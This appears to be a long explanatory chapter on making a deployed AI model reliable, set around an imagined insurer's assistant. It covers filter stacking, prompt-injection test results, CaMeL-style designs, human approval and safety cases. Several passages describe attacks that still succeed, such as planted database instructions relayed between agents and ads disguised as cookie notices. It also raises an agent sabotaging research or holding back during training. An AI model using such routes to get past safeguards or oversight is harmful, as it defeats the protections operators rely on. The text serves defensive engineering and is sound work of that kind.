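Developers need such tools more as models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, because a filter that reads only text can't inspect unwritten reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now works more on monitoring. Anthropic already runs such monitors in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so buyers should treat them as an addition to other safeguards.

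A business that rents its model can't build a probe, because it can't see the model's internal activity. It can still add filters that read text, or have the model write several answers and choose among them. The method in *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) scores each answer for helpfulness and risk and includes a standard refusal among the options. A small optimisation program then finds the most helpful choice whose added risk, compared with refusing, stays under a cap. If no answer qualifies, the customer gets the refusal. The method had the best balance between safety and helpfulness in 14 of 20 combinations of model and test.

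The program applies the cap exactly, but only to the scores. In the basic version, the scores come from the same model that wrote the answers, so a model that has wrongly learned that insulin treats low blood sugar may give that advice and also rate it as safe. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh treat the scores as noisy, and their guarantee holds only if the scoring errors stay within a known limit.

### When failure rates multiply

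Suppose that the assistant fails in one conversation in 10,000 and that a filter misses one failure in ten. The combined rate is one in 100,000, or ten failures a year. It is tempting to add a second filter that also misses one in ten and expect one failure a year. But the correct formula for two filters is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{model fails})\times P(\text{first misses}\mid\text{model fails})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{model fails, first misses})$$

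The last factor is the second filter's miss rate on cases the first filter missed. This equals the second filter's overall miss rate only if the two filters miss failures independently, but cases that are hard for one filter are often hard for the other.

When one event or input defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. This can happen without an attacker. Suppose the insurer's policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones, and the software that converts scanned letters to text sometimes drops the word "not". A surveyor writes that a leak was not sudden, but the assistant reads that it was and approves the claim. The output filter and the action filter read the same faulty text, which makes the payment look valid, so they let it through.

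Let five of the assistant's 100 yearly failures arise this way, so that both filters miss all five. Each filter also misses five of the other 95, independently of the other filter. Tested separately, each one still misses ten failures in 100, exactly as before. Together they let through

$$5+95\times\left(\tfrac{5}{95}\right)^2\approx 5.3$$

failures a year, over five times the number that multiplication predicted. A third filter of the same kind would bring this down only to 5.0. In general, if a share $c$ of the failures defeats every filter and each of $k$ filters independently misses a share $r$ of the rest, the share that gets through is

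$$c+(1-c)\,r^k$$

which never falls below $c$, however many filters the insurer buys. A check that looked at the scanned image would help far more than another filter reading the same text, even if it were less accurate overall.

In OpenAI's experiment with human attackers, Guo and colleagues had a second copy of the trained GPT-5-Mini check the first copy's answers for violations of the ranking, and counted an attack as failed if the second copy flagged one. Attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks with this check and 11.7% without it. If the second copy had independently missed one violation in ten, the rate with the check would have been nearer 1%. The measured improvement is uncertain because it amounts to 19 successes instead of 31 on about the same number of tasks, and attackers made fewer attempts per task with the check in place.

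The insurer can't easily measure how much its own filters overlap, because it needs to know how each one performs on the assistant's actual failures. By the rule of three, the insurer would need to see a filter catch about 30 such failures without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one in ten, and 300 to show that it misses fewer than one in 100. If the assistant fails 100 times a year, collecting 300 failures would take three years, and somebody would have to find them all. The insurer could provoke failures deliberately, but they might not be the kind that its customers cause. For much the same reason, Butler and Finelli refused to multiply the failure rates of separately written flight programs.

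### Two layers on Claude Opus 5

Anthropic uses two kinds of filter against prompt injection. Probes inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In some products, customers can also turn on "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

Anthropic also ran the July coding test, with Gray Swan's original Shade as the attacker, with the probes switched on. These are the results for models that reasoned before acting:

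| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no filters | With probes | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 29% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 91% |

For Opus 5, the probes also reduced the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to four. Cutting successes by two-thirds is a useful gain for a filter that needs little compute. The probes made hardly any difference for Mythos 5, though, so an operator can't assume that a reduction measured on one model will apply to another. The success rates alone don't show whether the attacks that succeed against Mythos 5 are also the ones the probes miss, or whether the probes work less well on that model's activity.

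The probes also didn't remove the weak spot in the test where Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. The share of successful attempts fell from 0.54% to 0.25%, but all the successes still came from one of the 14 scenarios. An attacker who had found that scenario would need about twice as many attempts to succeed.

Auto mode did better. In the browser test, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Opus 4.8 is a better test of the filters because it is much more vulnerable without them. About 406 of 1,290 attempts against it succeeded without filters, and one succeeded with auto mode on.

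Zero successes still leave room for a real failure rate. The ten attempts in an environment aren't independent, so it is safer to count environments. The calculation behind the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the share of environments that an attacker could beat within ten attempts:

$$1-0.05^{1/129}\approx 2.3\%$$

Up to about one environment in 43 could be vulnerable, and a test of this size would still find no vulnerabilities one time in 20. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give an upper bound ten times lower, but that assumption is unjustified.

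Even the 2.3% holds only if the 129 environments are a random sample of those where the insurer's agent will work. Anthropic instead chose them, with good reason, for the quality of their attacks and to make sure the model always saw the attack. An attacker is selective too, looking for the vulnerable claim types and sending only those. Since every environment contained an attack, the test couldn't show how often auto mode would stop a legitimate action.

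Anthropic writes that the two layers "fail independently", because one acts on data coming in and the other on actions going out. The arrangement is sensible, since an attack has to get past both. But this doesn't make the failures statistically independent, because an attack that gets past one layer may also be able to get past the other. Testing the claim would require results with each layer alone, and the browser test only compares using both layers with using neither.

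The combined result is still impressive. If the probes let through about 30% of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser, as they did in the coding test, then the action classifier missed fewer than one in 100 of those. Two layers with heavily overlapping weaknesses would probably not have done so well against these attacks. The result doesn't show how they would do against an attacker who had practised on both.

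### Whether stacking helps

A sceptic might say that these measures only stack one unreliable component on another. If a business doesn't trust its model's judgement, it has the same reason to distrust a second model that checks the first. *Managing the Stochastic* gives this objection some support, since it argues that ordinary software should enforce safety.

The objection is right that no number of filters brings the failure rate to zero, and the share of failures that gets past all of them is hard to measure. It is also right that the layers are often closely related. Anthropic builds its text filters from its own Claude models, and OpenAI's checking copy was the same model that was under attack. Extra layers can also do harm. When Guo and colleagues added several common safeguards to the newly trained GPT-5-Mini, some made it both less capable and less robust, although similar additions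 had helped the weaker original model.

But the same objection would apply to proofreaders and second signatures, which are useful despite it. A second check is useful if it catches some of what the first one missed. In the example of the faulty scans, two overlapping filters still reduced 100 failures a year to about five. Although OpenAI's checking copy was closely related to the model, it greatly slowed the progress of the attacker that OpenAI trained against it.

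How much a layer adds depends heavily on whether it has information the others lack. Adding a probe to a text filter, or a check on actions to a check on documents, is therefore usually better than adding a second text filter from another supplier. Filters are also more useful to the insurer where an ordinary program can't do the check. If 20 of its 100 yearly failures are dangerous advice, a filter that catches nine in ten would leave two a year. The insurer may not be able to do much better than that, because no ordinary program can tell whether a sentence about a gas leak is dangerous. A program can easily tell whether a refund is above $500, so the insurer doesn't need a filter for that rule.

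## Limits enforced by ordinary software and by people

Suppose a customer cancels her travel policy and asks the insurer's assistant for a $180 refund. If the assistant could move money itself, the payment would be only as reliable as the model. The insurer can instead let the model propose payments and have ordinary software decide which ones go ahead. The refund might then go through these steps:

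1. The customer logs in, and the login system attaches her customer number to the session.
2. The assistant reads her messages and fills in a request with the policy, the amount and a reason.
3. The payment service looks up the policy in the insurer's records. It checks that the policy belongs to the logged-in customer, that she has cancelled it, and that nobody has already refunded it.
4. It compares the amount with the refund due under the records, with the $500 ceiling, and with what is left of a daily total of $25,000 for all refunds.
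5. If every check passes, it schedules a payment to the bank account already on file and holds it for 24 hours, during which staff can cancel it.
6. It logs the request, the result of each check, and the name of anyone who cancels the payment.

Programmers have to write the software with care. If two requests arrive together when $400 remains under the daily limit, the service could approve both against the same $400, so it must check the total and reserve the money in a single step. If the connection drops and the assistant sends a request again, the service must recognise the duplicate. Programmers have decades of practice with such problems, and they can test the solutions without a language model.

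The daily total and the hold limit the damage when something gets past the other checks. The gang in the earlier example could have taken $50,000 in an afternoon with about a hundred successful forged invoices. With the daily total, the payment service would schedule at most 50 refunds of $500 that day, and staff could cancel those too if they noticed the fraud before the hold ended. An alert when refunds reach half the total would make them more likely to notice.

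Other actions need their own version of the hold. For example, the insurer can keep deleted customer records recoverable for a month, with backups that its agent, unlike the one at PocketOS, cannot delete. A disclosure cannot be undone, so the insurer has to prevent it.

### What no longer depends on the model

The checks settle some of the insurer's requirements and leave others where they were:

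| Requirement | Enforced by | Holds whatever the model outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $500, or above $25,000 a day in total | Payment service | Yes |
| Money goes only to the customer's account on file | Payment service | Yes |
| No refund that the records rule out | Payment service | Yes |
| The assistant reads only the logged-in customer's records | Database permissions | Yes |
| The loss really happened and the invoice is genuine | Evidence, and the model's reading of it | No |
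| Correct explanations of what a policy covers | Model and filters | No |
| No dangerous advice about a gas leak | Model and filters | No |
| A decent tone with a bereaved customer | Model and filters | No |

Each "yes" is reliable only if the software works, the records are right and the customer's password hasn't been stolen. Failures of these conditions are ordinary security problems that the insurer would have without any AI. Jailbreaks, typing errors and new versions of the model don't affect these conditions, so the insurer doesn't have to repeat 30,000 trials to confirm the $500 ceiling each time it changes models.

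The requirement about payments outside the policy's terms is now only partly guaranteed. If a customer invents a plausible $300 loss of a kind her policy covers, the claim passes every check and the insurer pays it. The software can limit how much the insurer loses this way, but it can't detect that the claim is false.

### Permissions and rules at each tool call

Security engineers try to give each program only the permissions its job requires, a principle called least privilege. The insurer's assistant needs to read one customer's records at a time, so its tool for reading policies can take the customer number from the login system instead of from the model. The tool then returns an error if a customer enters a stranger's policy number by mistake or if someone manipulates the model into requesting a stranger's records. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for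 Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend much the same for a shop's customer-service chatbot. The assistant could still read a stranger's medical letter if a clerk had misfiled it in the customer's folder.

Businesses can buy software that applies such limits to every tool an agent uses. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between an agent and its tools that blocks every call unless a written rule permits it. A sample rule in AWS's documentation lets a named user process refunds only below $500. A rule can combine facts from the login, such as the customer's tier, with values the model supplies, such as the refund amount. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always forbid.

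The rules are written in Cedar, a language that has no loops and keeps no memory between calls. This makes the checks fast and allows mathematical analysis of the rules, but Cedar can't add up a day's refunds. A rule that permits refunds below $500 would permit a hundred refunds of $499, so the insurer's payment service still has to track the daily total.

Rules can also be wrong. In one AWS example, a rule allows refunds only for customers whose tier is both gold and platinum, but a customer can't have two tiers. In another example, an engineer adds a condition to an exception, which looks stricter but lets more orders through. Cedar's analysis detects both problems, but it can't detect a rule that is consistent but out of date. If the payment service still had last year's 60-day limit for empty homes, it would approve the same 2,000 wrong claims a year that the assistant did in the earlier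 example.

A limit can also be too tight. If the insurer makes 50,000 refunds a year averaging $100, it refunds about $13,700 on an ordinary day, well within the daily limit. A storm that tripled the number of refunds would bring the day's total to about $41,000, which is over the limit, and honest customers would have to wait until somebody raised it.

Administrators can describe a rule in plain English and have a language model translate it into Cedar, but this lets the model's mistakes into the part of the system that was meant to be free of them. This seems acceptable if somebody who knows the refund terms reads the translated rules before they take effect. A person can review a dozen rules, but not a million conversations a year.

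### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Limits on amounts and accounts don't prevent an agent from taking a permitted action for a bad reason. For instance, an agent whose job includes cancelling policies might cancel one because of a line hidden in an invoice. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to stop such text from determining the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

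Suppose a claims clerk asks an agent built this way to pay the repair invoice on claim 4417. A "privileged" model sees the clerk's request but not the invoice, and writes a short program:

```
invoice = read_document(claim="4417", kind="invoice")
amount = quarantined_model("Extract the total in dollars", invoice)
pay_refund(claim="4417", amount=amount)
```

A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and labels each value with its source and who may read it. The amount came from a stranger's invoice, so it is labelled untrusted, as is anything calculated from it. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a rule and allows or blocks the call.

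If the invoice contains an instruction to cancel the policy, the quarantined model may accept it as genuine. But the program has no line that cancels a policy, and the model that could have written one was never given the invoice. At worst, the quarantined model returns the wrong amount.

The labels are meant to guard against a wrong amount. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), CaMeL by default blocks any tool call that uses untrusted data, so the clerk's payment wouldn't go through. The insurer would have to write a more permissive rule, perhaps one that lets an invoice amount reach the payment tool if it is at most $500 and the money goes to the customer's own account. Under that rule, a repair shop could still bill $499 for $200 of work.

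### What the separation costs

AgentDojo, the usual test for these designs, has 97 ordinary tasks for an agent with email, banking, messaging and travel tools, along with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Tallam and Miller report a 67% completion rate for CaMeL. When Nikolaou and colleagues reran the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29, while the paper's own rival design completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on the adapted CaMeL succeeded.

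These results come from different models and configurations, so they don't give a single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion, but they do suggest that the reduction comes from its label rules. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. It completed 67% and 71% of them with the label rules off and 37.5% with the rules on. Some tasks, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file, need untrusted data to reach a sensitive tool, so a strict rule makes them impossible.

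The other drawback is having to plan before seeing any data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using multi-step professional tasks without any label rules. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may therefore reduce this loss, though they won't help with a task that the rules forbid.

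How much this matters depends on what happens to the unfinished tasks. If the insurer's agent completes half of its refunds and passes the rest to clerks, it still saves a good deal of work. The same completion rate would be useless to a business that wants an agent to run tasks unattended all night.

### What an attacker can still do

CaMeL trusts the person making the request. That is reasonable when a clerk asks for a payment, but the insurer's assistant takes requests from customers, some of whom want refunds they aren't owed. CaMeL would protect such an assistant from instructions planted in invoices, but not from these customers. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL doesn't check the text people read. An agent summarising a document might repeat a planted line telling staff to forward the file to an outside address, and an employee might do it.

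Some attacks contain no stray instruction for the design to isolate. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on an information-tracking system with machine-checked proofs. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task in which the user had told the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. The attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. CaMeL's designers consider this case outside what their system is meant to prevent. The insurer faces a similar problem with a convincing forged invoice.

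The software that tracks the labels can have faults too. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into text, the software treated the result as trusted. They have a competing system to promote, but the flaw is specific enough for anyone to check. Deterministic software can still be incorrect, and in this case it would make the same mistake every time.

Teams of agents create another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Somebody had planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent correctly treated this instruction as data, but then included it in its own instructions to the agent that sent messages. That agent trusted what it received and sent the email. The insurer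 would have the same weakness if the agent that reads invoices passed its findings to the agent that pays them.

The remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with the labels still attached. In a test of 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected on its own, and none with the separate channels. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection, so the zero is weaker evidence of security than the design itself.

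An agent that works through a screen is harder to protect. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a model write a plan with branches for everything it might see, such as a cookie notice. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add new actions but could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and steer the agent into the branch that clicks on it. Rules don't help much, because a click at the same coordinates might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The insurer would do better to give its agent a refund tool with named fields than to let it operate the refund screen.

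### Simpler designs and commercial versions

CaMeL is an elaborate version of a simpler principle. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They describe six ways to arrange this:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action it picks, through the user's request |
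| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any data | The content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing the data, and another reads the data without tools | The values that the reading model returns |
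| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Values used in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The first step, which uses the message |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests two designs for a customer-service chatbot, where the most likely attacker is the customer. With context minimisation, the model turns the customer's request into a database search, and software deletes the original message before the model writes its reply. A customer asking for a car quote might also argue for a huge discount, but the model would no longer have that argument in front of it when writing the quote. An action selector, which restricts the model to a fixed list of actions, is safer still, but the chatbot then can't handle honest requests that nobody thought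 to put on the list.

These designs rule out an agent that can do anything, but many businesses don't have one anyway. In a survey of 500 large companies by Infosys and HfS Research, almost 60% said that their most advanced agents do simple, rules-based tasks (Business Standard, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, 2026). AWS objects that a fixed workflow defeats the purpose of using a language model, and prefers to let the agent choose its own steps within limits on what each tool may do. The insurer can do this for refunds, because the order in which the assistant asks its questions doesn't matter as long as the payment service makes its checks.

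Some requirements, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, depend on the order of actions. Rules that check one tool call at a time aren't well suited to enforcing them. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the agent's program into a diagram of every path it could take and checks the requirement on all of them before anything runs. It caught all seven of the unsafe plans they wrote for a security team, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose the plans to show what CaMeL's rules can't express, so the comparison doesn't measure how common such plans are.

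Microsoft sells a related approach. Its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, gained labels in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub's command-line coding agent too, and shows how labels can prevent an innocent leak. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. One message, from Priya, contains sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. Anything the agent writes after reading both may go only to people who could read both:

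$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\}$$

The agent therefore can't send Marco its reply without asking Alex first.

### Asking a person first

TechRepublic advises businesses to require human approval for every payment an agent makes. Whether this would make the insurer's refunds safer depends on how often the approver rejects a bad one. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. They also stop paying close attention when approval requests keep coming, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

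*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users are careless. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

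Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The overlap between the two checks is more useful than their separate rates for deciding whether to have both. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

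Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing approval requests with auto mode. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own, so a claims handler might well do better. But the results are bad enough that an insurer shouldn't assume its approvers catch most errors. It could test them by occasionally inserting a refund request they should reject.

Suppose that 50 of the insurer's 50,000 refunds a year are wrong but pass every software check. An employee who reviews all 50,000 and performs like Anthropic's testers would stop about seven. Now suppose that software picks out 1,000 unusual refunds, such as those based on an invoice from a new repair shop, and that these include 30 of the wrong ones. If the employee has time to examine them properly and catches 60% of the 30, she stops 18 while reading a fiftieth of the requests. The 60% is a guess, but users of Claude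 Code seem to give more thought to requests that are rarer and easier to read. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, though some of those rejections may only mean that they wanted something different.

The approver also has to be able to see the problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide stolen data in an email using invisible characters, and that most people can't judge a computer command. In Voroshilov's experiment, each improper email looked fine on its own. If the assistant writes the approver's summary, a false claim may look as convincing as a true one, so the approver should see the invoice and the policy record. Microsoft's approval messages can show where untrusted data came from, or who would gain access to a document.

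It therefore makes sense to save approval for actions that are rare, easy to understand and hard to undo. Tallam and Miller propose a similar scheme, in which reading public data needs only a basic check, changing the user's own files may need a quick confirmation, and wire transfers need stronger approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A $40 refund that staff can cancel within a day doesn't need the same treatment, and following TechRepublic's advice would use up attention that reviewers need for larger payments.

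### When the harm is in the words

None of these limits covers the assistant's advice about a gas leak, because giving advice needs no tool call. The insurer can still have software supply some of the wording. Software can fill in figures from the policy record, so that the assistant never writes the size of a refund itself. It can also detect the word "gas" and show a fixed message, written by a person, telling the customer to leave the building and call the emergency line. That message appears only if the customer uses a listed word or phrase, so a customer who writes that the kitchen smells of rotten eggs will get whatever the model writes, unless somebody thought to list that phrase too.

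## Deciding whether a deployment is reliable enough

After the tests, filters and payment limits, the insurer still expects some failures and has to decide whether to switch the assistant on. A deployment is reliable enough if the harm it is still likely to do stays within a tolerable loss, meaning the most harm the operator has decided beforehand to accept over a stated period. The insurer therefore can't decide from the failure rate alone. The judgement applies to one system in one use, so the same model might be reliable enough to refund travel policies but not to advise someone who smells gas.

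### Pricing the remaining failures

Suppose the insurer sorts its hundred failures a year by kind and estimates what each costs. If failures of kind $j$ happen with probability $p_j$ per conversation and cost $c_j$ on average, the expected loss from $Q$ conversations a year is

$$L=Q\sum_j p_j c_j$$

The figures below are invented. In this example, one piece of dangerous advice in 1,000 leads to a death, and the insurer counts a death as a loss of $10 million.

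| Kind of failure | Failures a year | Average cost | Yearly loss without limits | Yearly loss with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong refund | 74 | $300 | $22,200 | $22,200 |
| Refund with a misread decimal point | 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Disclosure of another customer's record | 5 | $4,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Dangerous advice | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | 100 | | $302,200 | $222,200 |

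The $500 ceiling and the database permissions prevent only 6% of failures, but they cut the expected loss by about a quarter. Most of that saving comes from one blocked payment, which would have cost nearly three times as much as the 74 ordinary wrong refunds combined. An insurer that tracked only its failure rate would hardly notice the improvement.

Dangerous advice makes up 90% of the remaining expected loss, averaging $200,000 a year, but no actual year will look like that average. In roughly 98 years out of 100 nobody dies, and in the other two someone does and the loss is at least $10 million. A large insurer could pay that, but a small broker running the same assistant would probably close. Ability to pay isn't the only consideration, because the insurer keeps the money the assistant saves while the customer bears the risk of bad advice.

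An average also doesn't show how large the loss can be in a year when many failures share a cause. Suppose an assistant makes no errors for nineteen years, then applies an outdated rule in the twentieth and makes 2,000 wrong refunds of $300. The average loss is $30,000 a year, but the full $600,000 is lost in one year. The insurer therefore needs limits on the loss in a bad year and from the worst single failure, as well as on the average annual loss.

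### Evidence about the model and about the deployment

Much of the evidence that a buyer can get from a supplier concerns the model alone. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that such evidence can't establish how a deployed system will behave. They write the system's behaviour as

$$B=f(M,S,C)$$

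where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is what the operator builds around them, such as prompts, documents and tools, and $C$ is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. Tests of $M$ determine $B$ only if $S$ and $C$ are fixed or make no difference.

Their example is two medical systems that use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave very differently, but a test of the model alone would give them the same score. The argument is sound, though model tests can still help a buyer rule out a supplier whose model does badly everywhere.

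Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran an experiment with three models and four set-ups, one of which prompted the model to help users check its answers. Two coders who didn't know which set-up they were reading scored 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for this kind of help. The prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in all four set-ups, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot. Each pairing of model and set-up had only about 15 transcripts, but the jump for Opus is far too large to be chance. An operator that has refined a prompt on one company's model can't assume it will have the same effect on another's.

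One objection is that businesses already test their live systems by tracking what users do and comparing versions. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree, but reply that clicks, response times, returning customers and completed tasks measure whether the business gets what it wants. An assistant that wrongly talked customers out of valid claims might do well on several of these measures. This reply is weaker when an operator grades its real conversations for safety failures, because those grades are evidence about the deployed system. Vishwarupe and colleagues come close to conceding this when they propose to standardise what practitioners already do.

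Their proposal includes a statement of which configurations each piece of evidence covers. The insurer could ask its supplier for that statement along with every failure rate. It would also have to run some tests that no supplier offers, because none of the 16 benchmarks Vishwarupe and colleagues examined scored whether an answer helps the user check it. For example, a customer who is told that her policy covers a slow leak is safer if the assistant also shows her the clause.

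### A safety case for refunds

Before a business can use test results to decide whether a deployment is reliable enough, somebody has to write down what each result is supposed to show. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The safety case starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. It also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

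Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case for an imagined agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers would train the agent through debates, in which two copies argue over an answer and a judge picks the winner. The case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to debate well.
2. An agent that debates well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
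3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a fixed bound, $\varepsilon$.
4. The setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

The fourth claim requires low stakes. If one decision can do at most $\rho$ harm, and the agent makes $k$ decisions before retraining corrects it, then $\rho k$ must be small compared with everything at stake. Where a single error can do great harm, the fourth claim is false however small $\varepsilon$ is. The third claim also fails, because retraining comes after the error, when the damage may already be done. Even when the stakes are low, Buhl and colleagues don't consider the argument strong with current techniques. Among other gaps, nobody yet knows how to make sure a model isn't holding back during training.

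The insurer's refunds are low-stakes in this sense, and they owe it to the payment service instead of to training. A safety case might claim that wrong refunds will cost at most $125,000 a year, on these grounds:

- The payment service never exceeds its $500 ceiling or its daily total of $25,000. The evidence is a code review and ordinary software tests.
- In normal use, the assistant makes at most 144 wrong refunds a year, costing no more than $72,000. The evidence is a test on 100,000 real conversations that turned up seven. (The figure of 144 is the upper end of the 95% interval.)
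- If something goes badly wrong, staff stop all refunds within two days, after a loss of at most $50,000. The evidence is a series of unannounced drills.

These add up to $122,000, assuming no more than one serious incident a year. The next step is to look for defeaters. Somebody might raise the daily total for a storm and forget to lower it, or the company might start selling pet insurance, which the 100,000 conversations didn't include. A thief might also take one $400 refund a day, which would never set off an alarm and would cost $146,000 in a year.

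The case as it stands fails because of the thief, so the insurer would have to add another check. If staff compared 400 randomly chosen refunds a month with the original documents, about three of the thief's would be among them. Writing the case down is useful mainly because it helps the insurer find gaps like this one before a thief exploits them.

The insurer can't make the same kind of case for advice about gas leaks, where one wrong answer could kill someone. Buhl and colleagues hope that the errors left after good training will tend to be less serious. The insurer could check this by grading the assistant's failures for severity, but with only 20 failures a year, it would learn little about an outcome that follows one in 1,000 of them. It would be safer to launch the assistant only for refunds and pass emergencies to a person.

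### What to test, and when

The evidence for a safety case comes from several sources, at different times:

| Evidence | When to gather it | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on real conversations | Before release | Common failures and their rate | Rare failures and new kinds of customer |
| Attacks on the insurer's own system | Before release and after major changes | Weak spots that an attacker could use | How often attackers will come, and what better ones could do |
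| Repeated runs of each case | During both kinds of test | Cases that passed by luck | Cases that nobody included |
| Regression tests | Before any change to the model, prompt, documents or rules | Old failures that have returned | New kinds of failure |
| Monitoring | Throughout use | Changes in traffic, and attacks in progress | Failures that look normal |
| Staged release | The first weeks of a new version | Large rises in the failure rate | Small rises and rare disasters |
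| A way to stop | Drills before release and regularly afterwards | Whether staff can act in time | Faults that nobody has noticed |

Saved conversations make realistic tests, but long ones are harder to reuse because the customer's later messages were replies to the old assistant. If the new assistant answers the first message differently, the rest of the transcript no longer fits. The insurer can test each answer separately by giving the new assistant the real conversation up to that point, and can use simulated customers or volunteers to test whole conversations.

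The test environment can also be wrong. Voroshilov, who simulated the asset manager whose agent emailed ineligible clients, found four silent faults in his own set-up. In one, the simulated database ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that misspelled a field when filtering contacts got all of them with no warning. In another, the order of the records made the agent look safer than it was by keeping ineligible people out of its reach. He found this second fault by asking how the environment might be protecting the agent, not from a failing test. He discarded 51 runs in all. The insurer should check its own tests by planting a few errors that they ought to catch.

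Testers who imitate attackers need time, because an attack can take many messages. Eraneos' *AI safety in production* describes a bank's assistant that refuses a direct request for account data but might reveal it over fifteen messages to someone posing as a compliance analyst. Eraneos sells audits that test for this, but its advice to find a failure first and then measure how often it happens is sensible, because a single alarming transcript doesn't show whether the problem affects one conversation in ten or one in 10,000.

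Repeated runs matter most for borderline cases. An assistant that fails a case one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single run, a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row, and a 4% chance of passing thirty.

A regression test is a saved case that the system must still pass after a change. The insurer might keep every conversation that ended in a failure, with the right outcome, and run each one thirty times before it accepts a new model or an edited prompt. Engineers will adjust the prompt until the saved cases pass, which can leave similar cases broken. Hiding some cases from them makes the test fairer.

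Once the assistant is in use, staff can't read every conversation. If they read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations a year, they will find about one of the hundred failures. In the earlier example, about 90% of the failures came from the 50,000 conversations that involved claims documents or harmful requests, so reading 10,000 of those would find about 18 failures. Staff should still read some of the other conversations, since a new kind of failure may appear where nobody expects it.

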